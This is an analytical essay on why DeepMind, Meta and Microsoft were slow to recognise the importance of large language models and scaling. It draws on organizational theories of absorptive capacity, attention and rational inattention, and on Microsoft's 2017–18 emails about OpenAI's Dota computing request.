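In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, written after ChatGPT's release, former DeepMind employee Jonathan Godwin points to what the laboratory rewarded. He notes that GPT-3 did not "solve" anything, whereas a team working on Go knows when it has won. Nobody knew in advance how long GPT-3 would need to train before it counted as an achievement, and question-answering tests did not capture what it was like to use. OpenAI did have the scaling law, which predicted the model's loss, but reaching a particular loss, such as 1.73, does not win a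 team recognition.

Godwin also thinks a laboratory that measures itself by papers in elite journals is unlikely to spend heavily on a project with no clear route to one. Conference reviewers often rejected engineering papers for lack of novelty, calling them "just engineering". Comparatively few of GPT-3's authors had traditional elite backgrounds in machine learning. In 2019, the project could also easily have failed at great expense.

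The publication argument is weaker than it looks. Godwin had to correct a statement about whether the GPT-3 paper had got into the major conferences, and it won a best-paper award at one of the largest, NeurIPS, in 2020. Still, a researcher choosing a project in 2019 could not have counted on that. Godwin's point about prestige has better support. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. He also interviewed Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who liked how much OpenAI respected engineers but had an obvious interest in making it look good by comparison.

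All three men think DeepMind had the skill to build GPT-3, and Branwen and Godwin both think its culture favored new ideas over making an existing one bigger. Only Hassabis can report his own reasons. Godwin knew the culture from the inside, but he does not claim he was present when anyone turned down a large language model. His account of cause and effect is therefore also an inference, though better informed than Branwen's.

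DeepMind's next step offers some evidence about which explanation matters more. In December 2021, nineteen months after OpenAI described GPT-3, DeepMind published results for Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. According to Fortune (2021), Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing very large models on many tasks, especially questions about specialized subjects, and equal or nearly equal on others. If a general contempt for engineering had been the main obstacle, DeepMind would probably have taken longer to catch up. But after GPT-3, DeepMind also had a result to beat, which Godwin says had been missing, so a culture that needed targets could have moved just as quickly.

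### LeCun's case at Meta

Yann LeCun drew nearly the opposite conclusion from GPT-3. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta) and had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. His starting point was close to Hassabis's. In August 2020, *Facebook AI Chief Pushes the Technology's Limits* (Rosenbush, 2020) described him as one of a handful of scientists trying to make machines learn more like babies, who learn about gravity by dropping spoons from their high chairs.

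That October LeCun wrote that GPT-3 was "not very good" at answering questions or holding a dialogue, according to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020). He compared scaling up language models to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". He cited a test by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former Facebook colleagues had helped start. Nabla found GPT-3 useful for simple administrative work but unreliable on medical questions. It overlooked a patient's 6 p.m. deadline while discussing an appointment, and some of its mental-health advice was reckless.

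The test was a fair one for anyone who wanted to use GPT-3 in a clinic that autumn, although OpenAI had already warned against doing so. It was much less useful for predicting how the next model would perform. For that, LeCun would have needed a smaller model's answers to the same questions, to see how fast the answers were improving.

LeCun's deeper objection, which did not depend on GPT-3's mistakes, was to training on language alone. In 2022, he and Browning argued in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained this way would never approximate human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". LeCun later gave a version of this argument with numbers in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, so by the age of four a child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes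 through the eyes. (At that rate, it takes about nine and a half hours a day for four years.) A large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, a fiftieth as much, though a person would need 170,000 years to read it.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what the child saw a moment earlier, whereas writers leave out repetitive detail. People who are blind from birth take in far fewer bytes and still learn to reason.

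In the same interview, LeCun argued that models that write one piece of text at a time are inherently unreliable on long answers. If each piece has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, that is about 37% after 100 pieces and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun called independence a very strong assumption, and the argument fails because of it. Errors do not accumulate in this way when a model can notice a mistake and go back, or when a computer checks its work line by line, as in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported.

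In October 2023, LeCun posted that language models had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities" and that making them larger and training them on more data would not fix this (LeCun, 2023). In January 2025, he told an interviewer "Scaling is saturating", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*.

This has done badly as a forecast about reasoning. By October 2026 LeCun was saying that AI can prove mathematical theorems, according to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), and that language models excel at coding and mathematics, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). He explained that these tasks involve predictable sequences. But proving theorems was a standard example of reasoning in 2023, and he did not exempt it then. In his defense, companies got these results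 partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so his narrower claim that size and data would not be enough is harder to settle.

LeCun has not changed his mind about the physical world. He told the same audience in Seoul that understanding language "turns out to be easy" compared with understanding the real world, and that no robot could yet do what a ten-year-old can do without training. He wants to build world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change if they take a particular action and use those predictions to plan. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and raised a reported $1 billion to pursue the idea at a new company, AMI Labs. Others have made similar moves. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*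 (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end.

This scientific disagreement is unresolved, and a good record on mathematics doesn't settle it. LeCun will have been wrong on the main point if systems built around language models learn unfamiliar household work as readily as they learned programming, but he will have been right early if that takes a system that learned mostly by watching and acting.

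LeCun's analogy could mislead a company, though. High-altitude airplanes don't go to the moon, but a firm that refused to build airplanes for that reason would have missed the airline business. His arguments were about whether language models lead to human-level intelligence, which is a separate question from whether they'd make an important product. Meta seems to have kept the two questions apart to some extent, since it built and released its Llama language models while he was its chief AI scientist. That makes it hard to blame his views for whatever Meta did late.

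### Why a research group should help

Economists have a well-known argument that firms need their own researchers to benefit from research done elsewhere. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it, and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Someone who has never trained a neural network can read the transformer paper, but will struggle to see why it matters or to reproduce it.

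Their model puts this in one equation:

*z* = *M* + γ(θ*R* + *T*)

Here *z* is the knowledge a firm gains and *M* is its own research. *R* is its competitors' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The important term is γ, the fraction of the leaked research and *T* that the firm can absorb. It lies between zero and one and rises with *M*.

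Suppose there are 100 units of knowledge outside a firm. If the firm does 10 units of research and absorbs 20% of the outside knowledge, it gains 30 units. If it doubles its research to 20 units and can then absorb 35%, it gains 55. The extra research adds 10 units directly and 15 by helping the firm learn more from others.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea with data on about 1,700 business units of American manufacturers and found that research spending varied with how hard the relevant outside knowledge was to learn, broadly as the model predicts. This shows that firms spend as though research helps them learn from others, but not that firms with more research recognized important advances sooner.

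The AI cases support Cohen and Levinthal's theory about how organizations assimilate outside work, but not about how they recognize its value. Facebook's two researchers could build a strong Go program within a year of the December 2014 papers because they already understood neural networks, and DeepMind could build Gopher for a similar reason. DeepMind could also have easily reproduced GPT-2 in 2019, but did not think it was worth much. Assimilating work and recognizing its value are different abilities, though Cohen and Levinthal group them together and represent both with a single parameter, γ.

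### When expertise gets in the way

One reason for this is the competency trap, which Barbara Levitt and James March described in *Organizational Learning* (1988). An organization that does well with an inferior method keeps practicing it and never gets enough experience with a better one to make it worth using. For example, a laboratory's usual method might score 70 on some measure, while a new method scores 40 at first but would reach 90 after a year's work. If the laboratory compares the two each quarter and picks the winner, it will choose the old method every time. DeepMind had spent years getting better at reinforcement learning in games, and every success gave it more people, tools and reputation tied to that approach.

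Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) describes a well-documented case of experts misreading a rival's work. In the 1970s Kasper Instruments was a leading maker of aligners, which position a circuit pattern over a silicon wafer for printing. When Canon brought out a better aligner, Kasper's engineers, who knew more about aligners than almost anyone, examined it using the criteria they used for their own machines and pronounced it merely a copy. Canon's advance was a redesign of the mechanism that set the gap between pattern and wafer. Kasper's engineers missed it because they did not consider that mechanism important.

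Groups may also become more insular with age. *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1982), by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen, covers 50 project teams in one company's research laboratory. Managers' ratings of the teams and the teams' communication with outside experts both tended to fall once members had worked together for about five years. The study can't rule out that older teams had duller projects. At Microsoft, researchers considered their own work more advanced than OpenAI's.

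A randomized study gives stronger evidence that experts mark down new work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 researchers at a medical school each score 15 randomly assigned research proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, and also to highly novel ones. Because the assignment was random, the experts' lower scores were not due to their receiving worse proposals. Some of the low scores may have been deserved, since someone who knows a field can see more of a plan's flaws. The study did not test which proposals would have worked.

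Branwen quotes a related idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected that the engineers who best understood advanced robots would be the last to believe the robots had real minds. Similarly, someone who knows that a language model only predicts the next piece of text can easily assume there is nothing more to it. This explanation is appealing but incomplete, since the people at OpenAI who bet on language models knew the mechanism just as well.

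DeepMind's expertise seems to have delayed its recognition of language models' potential but helped with nearly everything after that. Had Hassabis changed his mind at GPT-2 instead of GPT-3, he would have gained about fifteen months. But a company without DeepMind's researchers might still have been unable to build anything like Gopher by the end of 2021, even if it had been convinced the day GPT-2 came out. The convictions that delayed DeepMind also led to AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, and reinforcement learning became valuable again once companies used it to teach language models to reason. A lab that dropped its own program for every promising outside result would probably have done worse.

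DeepMind had too little disagreement. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm whose experts all know the same things will absorb less new knowledge than one whose knowledge is more varied. Sutskever had worked on AlphaGo and had much the same training as the people who doubted language models, but he drew the opposite conclusion about scale. He worked at Google until 2015, when he left to help found OpenAI.

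## How organizations distribute attention

A researcher who has interpreted a result correctly still needs someone with a budget to spend time on it. That person usually has more to read than anyone could, and the organization's meetings, reports and job descriptions determine much of what reaches them. Management researchers tend to blame this routing when a company neglects something its own staff know. Economists offer a less damning explanation, that examining information takes time and effort, and most of it isn't worth examining.

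### Scarce attention

In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon*, 2015).

Most of the burden therefore falls on the reader. An engineer can send a report to 200 managers in a second, but if each of them spends half an hour reading it, that takes 100 hours of the company's time.

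Simon concluded from this that a new department or computer system eases the load on everyone else only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks", meaning that it absorbs more of the information others used to receive than it sends out. Suppose a company's new AI research team sends 50 managers a weekly digest that takes an hour to read. If the digest replaces 20 minutes a week that each manager spent skimming AI news, their total reading time rises from about 17 hours a week to 50. The team would do better to write only when a result affected a manager's plans, but it would need to know those plans.

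Dividing up the work also helps people cope, because each person can ignore whatever belongs to someone else. But it affects what they notice. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* describes a 1958 study in which Simon and DeWitt Dearborn found that industrial executives noticed the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's tasks and goals. A result that belongs to no department may therefore go unread.

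### Ocasio's model

William Ocasio turned these ideas into a general account of how firms behave, the attention-based view. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) argues that what a firm does depends on what its decision-makers attend to, which in turn depends on the situations the firm puts them in.

The model starts with issues and answers. Issues are the categories people in a firm use to make sense of events, such as problems, opportunities and threats. Answers are the responses available to them, such as routines, projects and proposals. At Tarn, the invented company that handles messages for airlines, the product managers' issues might be outages, contract renewals and late releases. Their answers might be to call out the engineers, offer a discount and add staff. Ines's finding that a new AI model handles 210 of 300 refund requests fits none of these issues, so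 even a manager who reads it has no obvious category for it.

Issues and answers reach people through what Ocasio calls channels, which are concrete things like meetings, quarterly reports and budget requests. The details of a channel affect what people think about in it. In his example, a committee that meets in a factory thinks of production problems more easily, while companies often meet off-site when they want people to challenge the usual answers. The agenda and the length of the meeting matter too. Ines's result would get little thought as the ninth item in an hour-long meeting that began with last week's outage.

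Ocasio drew part of his evidence that settings direct attention from field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered even less where there was a single piece of litter, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. This is good evidence that small features of a setting can change what individuals notice, but the experiments did not test whether the same is true of executives making decisions in organizations.

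The last part of the model determines who takes part in which channel and what counts as important there. Ocasio calls these arrangements attention structures, and they include:

- **Rules:** the mostly unwritten principles about how to interpret events and what earns rewards. In the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders had in mind IBM's early misjudgment of the personal computer, and they saw their main challenge as surviving each shift in the dominant technology. Ocasio thinks this helps explain why Microsoft responded so vigorously when Netscape took an early lead in internet software.
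- **Resources:** the firm's money, staff, equipment and skills. People tend to favor answers that use what the firm already has.
- **Relationships:** the division of jobs, and the influence that some people have over others. A chief executive can shape what a pay committee decides without being a member or attending the meeting.

Because of these structures, a firm's strategic planners may discuss a technology as a long-term threat while its investment committee, which has different members and works from different forms, sees it as a drain on this year's cash. The firm can therefore fail to fund an AI strategy that everyone endorses.

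Ocasio concluded that small differences in channels can decide whether a firm adapts. He considered it a strength that his model can explain both firms that adapt and firms that don't, but this also makes the model hard to refute. He acknowledged that the model was still fairly primitive and that its mechanisms were general and abstract.

Brielmaier and Friesl (2022) reviewed 173 studies in *The attention-based view* and found that most dealt with whole organizations and few with the particular situations, such as board meetings, in which people allocate their attention. They also doubted some of the causal claims. For instance, if firms with more diverse top managers perform differently, a change of direction at the firm might have caused both the hiring and the performance. The email thread in which Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI's game-playing research is interesting partly because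 researchers rarely see these channels from the inside.

### Channels that mirror the product

Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) describes how engineers at Kasper Instruments dismissed Canon's better machine as a copy of their own. It also explains how a company's internal communications can hide a change in technology. Its central distinction is between a product's components and its architecture, the way the components fit together.

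Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. It has one group for the blades and another for the motor, and because those parts affect each other, the groups share a supervisor and meet every week. The people who design the controls have learned to pay attention to the motor's torque and ignore other details, such as what it is made of. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at how the motor sits in its housing. These habits save time, and after some years nobody has to think about them.

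Then a competitor brings out a portable fan. It has a blade, a motor and controls, so the company's experts recognize every part. But the motor now sits in the room with the user, and size, weight and airflow affect one another in new ways. The blade and motor groups keep meeting every week, and may not realize they are discussing the wrong things until their own portable fan fails. Central air conditioning would have been a bigger technical change but easier to notice, since the company would clearly have needed people who understood compressors.

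Henderson and Clark tested the idea on Kasper's industry, which made aligners for chip production. They spent two years collecting data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The machines' architecture changed four times while the core technologies stayed largely the same, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Perkin-Elmer had 78% of sales of one generation of machines, 10% of the next and less than 1% of the one after that. GCA overtook Perkin-Elmer, but its share fell from 55% to 12% when Nikon arrived.

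Besides Canon's machine, Kasper had a warning from customers, who complained that its own version of the new type of aligner was inaccurate. The complaints reached people who could act on them, but those people blamed errors in the customers' processing of the wafers, which had been the usual cause of trouble with Kasper's older machines. They spent very little time on the mechanism that was at fault.

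GCA most resembles the fan company. It had organized its engineers by component, and its departments communicated along lines that followed the design of its existing machine. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted into the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA had the job of understanding such connections. GCA's engineers kept improving the parts but still could not work out why Nikon's machine was better.

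The study has limits. Henderson and Clark largely assumed that a firm's channels come to mirror its product, which they called an approximation. They picked this industry partly because it offered several examples of what they were looking for. They also acknowledged other causes, including rapid changes of top management at Kasper. They did their interviews years after many of the events, though they sent their histories back to the participants for correction.

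ChatGPT partly resembles an architectural innovation because it combined a language model, human ratings and reinforcement learning, all of which already existed. A laboratory with one group for language and another for reinforcement learning could have kept up with both fields without making anyone responsible for combining them. This is an inference from the theory, and no record shows that it happened at Google or DeepMind. GPT-3 fits the theory badly because it was mainly a much larger version of a known design, so Henderson and Clark's work doesn't explain why DeepMind discounted language models before 2020.

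### What executives attend to

Researchers can't observe attention directly across many firms, so they look for traces of it in documents. *Cognition and Renewal* (Eggers and Kaplan, 2009) tracks when communications-technology firms entered the market for fiber-optic products. It tests whether the timing depended on what each firm's chief executive was paying attention to, measured by counting words in texts.

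The researchers used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a firm enters in a given period if it hasn't entered already. This let them include firms that never entered during the study. In a made-up example, if 10% of the remaining firms enter each year, 41% will have entered after five years. If the chief executive's attention raises the yearly chance to 15%, the five-year total rises to 56%.

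Eggers and Kaplan found that firms entered the fiber-optics market sooner when their chief executives paid more attention to the technology and the industry it affected, and later when they paid more attention to existing technologies. Attention to the new technology may also have strengthened the effect of a firm's existing orientation towards the affected industry. A companion study, *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives* (Kaplan, 2008), used data from 71 communications firms and found that the chief executive's thinking, the firm's capabilities and its incentives were separately associated with subsequent investment in optical technology.

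These are associations, and the cause could run the other way. A chief executive may start talking about a market because the company has already decided to enter it. Word counts also measure what executives chose to put in writing, which may differ from what they spent their time on.

Newer studies have the same weakness but measure more than the amount of attention. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) reviews recent work, including a study of American banks from 2002 to 2010. Banks whose top managers' attention was more focused and consistent were better able to break with past practice in the mortgage crisis by cutting their exposure to real estate loans. Another study, of 327 American firms from 2003 to 2017, used patents to measure the breadth of each firm's technical knowledge and transcripts of earnings calls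 to measure whether managers talked about the long or the short term. Broad knowledge was more likely to lead to growth where managers looked further ahead. This suggests that a company with excellent researchers may get little from them if its managers focus on the short term.

The review also describes a large restructuring at the telecommunications company Ericsson that disrupted many of the channels staff had relied on. Employees revived some channels and built others by combining old ones with new elements. Ocasio's original model mostly described how structure shapes attention, but Ericsson's employees also changed the structure to regain attention.

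Joseph, Ocasio and their coauthors reject the idea that an organization has a fixed stock of attention, because an organization can spread issues among more people. They say AI might lift the old limits on how much information managers can handle, but they leave open how it will affect focus. By Simon's test, a program that summarizes reports will help only if people stop reading the originals.

### When ignoring something is rational

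Economists who study rational inattention start from the assumption that gathering and processing information takes time and effort. The model below covers a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to reorganize a product around a new technology.

Acting yields a return of *v*, which the organization doesn't know in advance, and not acting yields 0. The organization can choose how thoroughly to investigate, but each unit of uncertainty it removes subtracts λ (lambda) from its return. Uncertainty is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss removes about 0.69 of them.

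Since there are only two choices, any investigation amounts to an alarm. If the alarm sounds, the organization acts, and otherwise it does nothing. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. An alarm changes the probabilities the organization gives to the possible values of *v*. Call the information in the alarm *D*. It is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability), using the new probabilities.
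2. Each alarm brings in the average of *v* under the new probabilities and costs λ*D*. Silence carries some information too, which can only add to the cost. So if the alarm sounds with probability *p*, the net benefit of investigating is at most *p* × (average *v* after an alarm − λ*D*).
3. The best alarm multiplies the old probability of each *v* by e^(*v*/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Putting those probabilities into the bracket in step 2 gives λ × ln(average of e^(*v*/λ)), where the average uses the old probabilities. No other alarm gives more.
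4. If that average is 1 or less, its logarithm is zero or negative, and no investigation is worth its cost. If the average is above 1, an alarm that sounds rarely enough is worth having, because the extra cost from silence shrinks faster than the benefit as *p* gets smaller.

So the organization never looks if

average of e^(*v*/λ) ≤ 1

Suppose that acting on a new AI technique pays +10 if it turns out to be a real capability shift, which has probability *g*, and −1 if it doesn't. The organization ignores the matter when

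*g* × e^(10/λ) + (1 − *g*) × e^(−1/λ) ≤ 1

With λ = 5, this becomes 7.39*g* + 0.819(1 − *g*) ≤ 1, which holds when *g* is no more than 2.76%. With λ = 10, it becomes 2.72*g* + 0.905(1 − *g*) ≤ 1, and the cutoff rises to 5.25%. The same reasoning with the signs reversed shows when the organization acts without investigating, because it is already confident enough:

| Cost of information (λ) | Ignores the matter | Investigates | Acts without looking |
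|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *g* up to 2.76% | 2.76% to 20.4% | *g* from 20.4% |
| 10 | *g* up to 5.25% | 5.25% to 14.3% | *g* from 14.3% |

As information gets more expensive, both cutoffs close in on 9.1%, the point at which acting blindly breaks even.

If a technique has a 4% chance of being a real shift, an organization with λ = 10 does not look at it. With λ = 5, the organization looks, but so briefly that it still fails to act on about 64% of the real shifts among such techniques, because the benefit of looking harder would not justify the extra attention. If its estimates of *g* and λ are right, neither choice is a mistake, so an organization with a good policy can still miss shifts it could have foreseen.

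In practice, λ depends heavily on the reader. A prediction loss of 1.73 is informative to someone who trains language models, but a product manager would need a long explanation first. λ also rises when the reader has more pressing work, such as during an outage. It rises again with each additional layer of managers who have to understand a result before passing it on. Restating the result in terms of the reader's own decisions ("it could handle 70% of our refund requests") lowers λ without adding any evidence.

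Incentives affect attention mainly through *v*. Jonaityte and Warglien report that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, analyzing jobs with several tasks, showed that raising the pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The product head at Tarn, whose results depended on hourly billing, could expect to lose by acting on Ines's test even if the company would have gained. The +10 in the example therefore has to be the payoff to whoever decides whether to look.

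### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations overlap, because a firm's structure may be a sensible response to limited attention. Jonaityte and Warglien describe a model by Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos in which each worker observes one task and must coordinate with the others. When attention is scarce, a worker who sees that conditions have changed may still follow the standard procedure, because colleagues who missed the message would keep following it. Everyone is choosing reasonably, though to an outsider the firm would look trapped by its routines. Dividing the work more finely makes the organization more rigid.

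One way to separate the explanations is to change the stakes while keeping the channels the same. If the prize in the example rises from 10 to 20 with λ at 10, the cutoff falls from 5.25% to about 1.5%, so an organization that weighs effort against reward would start looking at the technique with a 4% chance. If structure is the cause, little will change until someone puts the technique on an agenda.

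The opposite test changes the channel but keeps the stakes the same. A company could randomly choose whether to present a one-page result first or last in otherwise similar meetings, or which of two equally expert committees receives it. A large difference in how people responded would suggest that structure was the cause. Little such evidence exists. Jonaityte and Warglien found that researchers had run very few laboratory experiments on attention in organizations, and in 2024 Joseph and colleagues were still calling for studies that could identify its causal effects.

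A record of everything an organization ignored would also help show why it ignored those things. If the effort of looking explains the neglect, and the organization's beliefs are accurate, the ignored matters should rarely turn out to be valuable. At λ = 10 in the example, at most 5.25% of them should be valuable. If 15% were, effort alone could not explain the neglect. Neglect caused by the organization's structure should also cluster in predictable places, especially between departments. GCA's trouble with Nikon fits that pattern, but Henderson and Clark were looking for such cases, and nobody has a full list of the AI results that any large company passed over.

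Kasper is the hardest case for rational inattention to explain, because its engineers had already made the effort to evaluate Canon's machine but judged it by the wrong features. An economist could reply that checking each further feature would have taken more effort. But almost any neglect looks rational if λ can be set as high as necessary, so a fair test has to measure λ separately, for example from the hours of skilled work that a proper check takes.

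The difference matters when a company chooses a remedy. If Tarn's product managers ignored Ines because her results took too long to understand, a one-paragraph summary might have been enough. If no meeting at Tarn covered anything except outages, renewals and releases, she could have shortened the email to one line and still received no reply.

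## How Microsoft judged OpenAI's game-playing research

Microsoft's leaders paid attention to OpenAI from the start. In December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team whether Microsoft had been invited to take part. When an OpenAI program beat a professional at the video game Dota 2 on August 11, 2017, Nadella congratulated Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chair, the same day. Later that month Altman asked him for about $300 million worth of computing. Microsoft's senior technical executives debated OpenAI's requests until January 2018 and turned them down. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

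Their emails are public because Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, notes that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk lost in 2026 because he sued too late, according to The American Lawyer (2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of these years was right.

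### What Microsoft was already paying

OpenAI already rented computers from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at a large discount. The draft terms of September 16, 2016, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, offered $60 million of computing at list prices for $10 million over three years. Four days later, Musk's chief of staff wrote that Microsoft would do the agreement "for a full $50m". This was almost certainly the size of the discount, although GeekWire took it in 2024 to mean that OpenAI would pay $50 million. Altman had told Musk in August 2016 that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), and a year later Brett Tanzer of Azure still described the deal as $10 million for $60 million.

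In the email, quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, Tanzer also wrote that Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million on the deal. If OpenAI paid $10 million, Microsoft must have estimated its own costs at about $25 million, or 42% of the list price.

Microsoft accepted the loss mainly for publicity. An internal slide deck from August 2016 listed "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics chips (GPUs), and the chance to reach new developers and startups. But Musk said the draft terms made him nauseous because they required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Microsoft dropped that requirement, giving up the right to insist on much of the publicity it was paying for. Its executives later complained that they were getting too little of it.

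### The request for $300 million

In June 2017, Musk phoned Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for the Dota project. Musk's lawyers say Nadella agreed to provide more discounted computing, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. But in an email after the call, Musk wrote that there was a good chance Microsoft would do it, and Nadella had promised only to discuss it with the cloud team.

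Altman's email in August proposed a joint team to take on the full five-a-side game. He thought the project would lead to major breakthroughs but would need "probably something like $300M at Azure list prices", and OpenAI could fund only part of that. He didn't explain the figure, but it roughly matches Musk's request. At the list price of $1.15 per GPU-hour, running 10,000 GPUs continuously for three years would cost $302 million.

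Jason Zander, who ran Azure, reported that the public relations and marketing staff were against it. They had taken Nadella's earlier guidance to mean that Microsoft did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Zander thought they were reading it too literally. He was willing to go ahead if Azure broke even, or if the loss was small enough to count as a marketing expense.

A few days later Zander told Nadella that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million, which made it "a non-starter". To make financial sense, he wrote, it would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently some other way (Warren, 2026, *Microsoft was worried OpenAI would run off to Amazon and ‘shit-talk’ Azure*). The two figures are consistent if Azure made about 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue.

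Altman then made a smaller proposal. OpenAI would work with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and share its technology and intellectual property in return for more support for the Dota research. Altman hoped reinforcement learning would make Microsoft's games stand out. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the extra $35–50 million in Azure credits from its own budget.

### The January 2018 thread

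On January 10, 2018, Nadella reopened the question with his senior executives. He mentioned that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The replies quoted by PC Gamer and GeekWire answer several different questions:

| Executive | Question he was answering | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, chief executive | Could OpenAI's research help Microsoft's own? | OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's teams or partners were, but Microsoft only rented it hardware and learned nothing from the work |
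| Kevin Scott, chief technology officer | Is AGI close, and what would Microsoft get for its money? | He was highly skeptical of a breakthrough and saw little marketing benefit so far |
| Harry Shum, head of AI and research | Does OpenAI have a breakthrough to show? | He had seen none on a visit about a year earlier, and the deal made no financial sense |
| Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher | Does the work suit Microsoft's aim of extending human abilities? | He had suggested this to OpenAI and sensed little interest |
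| Jason Zander, head of Azure | What if OpenAI leaves and then succeeds? | It might take a big innovation to Amazon, so Microsoft should be sure it was giving up nothing unique |

Each man's question came largely from his job, as the attention-based view of the firm would predict. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Horvitz suspected that OpenAI wanted to show how AI can "crush humans" because Musk wanted people to worry about AI. The Dota result would have had the same technical significance even if both men were right.

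The mention of AGI probably made the discussion worse. Scott and Shum had good reason to doubt that human-level AI was about to arrive, and that claim was easy to reject. But OpenAI had beaten professionals at a complicated game by training a fairly simple method with a great deal of computing power. Rejecting the AGI claim left open the more useful question of whether other simple methods, including ones that mattered to Microsoft's products, would improve as much with more computing power. Nobody asked this in the published messages. Nadella came closest when he wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead.

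Zander had the best rule for the decision, which was that a small chance of a breakthrough might be worth paying for even if he didn't expect one. (Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) first attributed Zander's email to Horvitz and later corrected this.) Scott listed "what-if" scenarios that could change his mind, though he thought none of them likely.

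Microsoft passed, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. In the published emails, the executives had worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon.

### What the Dota result implied

Some people at OpenAI had already drawn a broader conclusion from the work, that AI would improve with more computing power. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman that researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, which made it practical to run experiments a hundred times larger. The Dota program got better as OpenAI added computing power. In July Sutskever wrote that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been "right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. OpenAI now says its research in early 2017 convinced it that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing.

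Microsoft's executives did not receive those emails, but they could have read the main point in *More on Dota 2*, which OpenAI posted days after the win. OpenAI argued in the post that, with enough computing power, a program that plays against itself can go from far below human level to far above it.

Microsoft also had evidence that almost nobody else could see. Tanzer noted that OpenAI would use up its three years of discounted computing in half the time. Azure's managers treated this as a cost overrun. They could also have seen it as an early sign of how much computing AI research would need, although people tend to use more computing when they get it at a sixth of the price.

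Sutskever's full argument might not have persuaded Microsoft's executives even if they had seen it. In his July email, he also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing mathematical theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there would be convincing chatbots. By July 2020, only the chatbots were close. A skeptical executive who checked these forecasts when they came due would have had good reason to distrust Sutskever, even though he was right about computing.

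Microsoft could have checked the claim about computing without accepting the forecasts or giving OpenAI anything. Its researchers could have trained one of their own language or speech models with ten times the usual computing and measured the improvement. They would probably have discovered that Microsoft's systems were bad at training large models, which Scott learned more painfully roughly a year later.

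### Why Scott changed his mind

In October 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that was very good at interpreting sentences and answering questions about text. On June 12, 2019, Scott emailed *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019) to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. The email became public through the government's antitrust case against Google. In it, Scott wrote that when the leading AI labs were competing over game-playing stunts, he had been "highly dismissive of their efforts", and that this had been a mistake.

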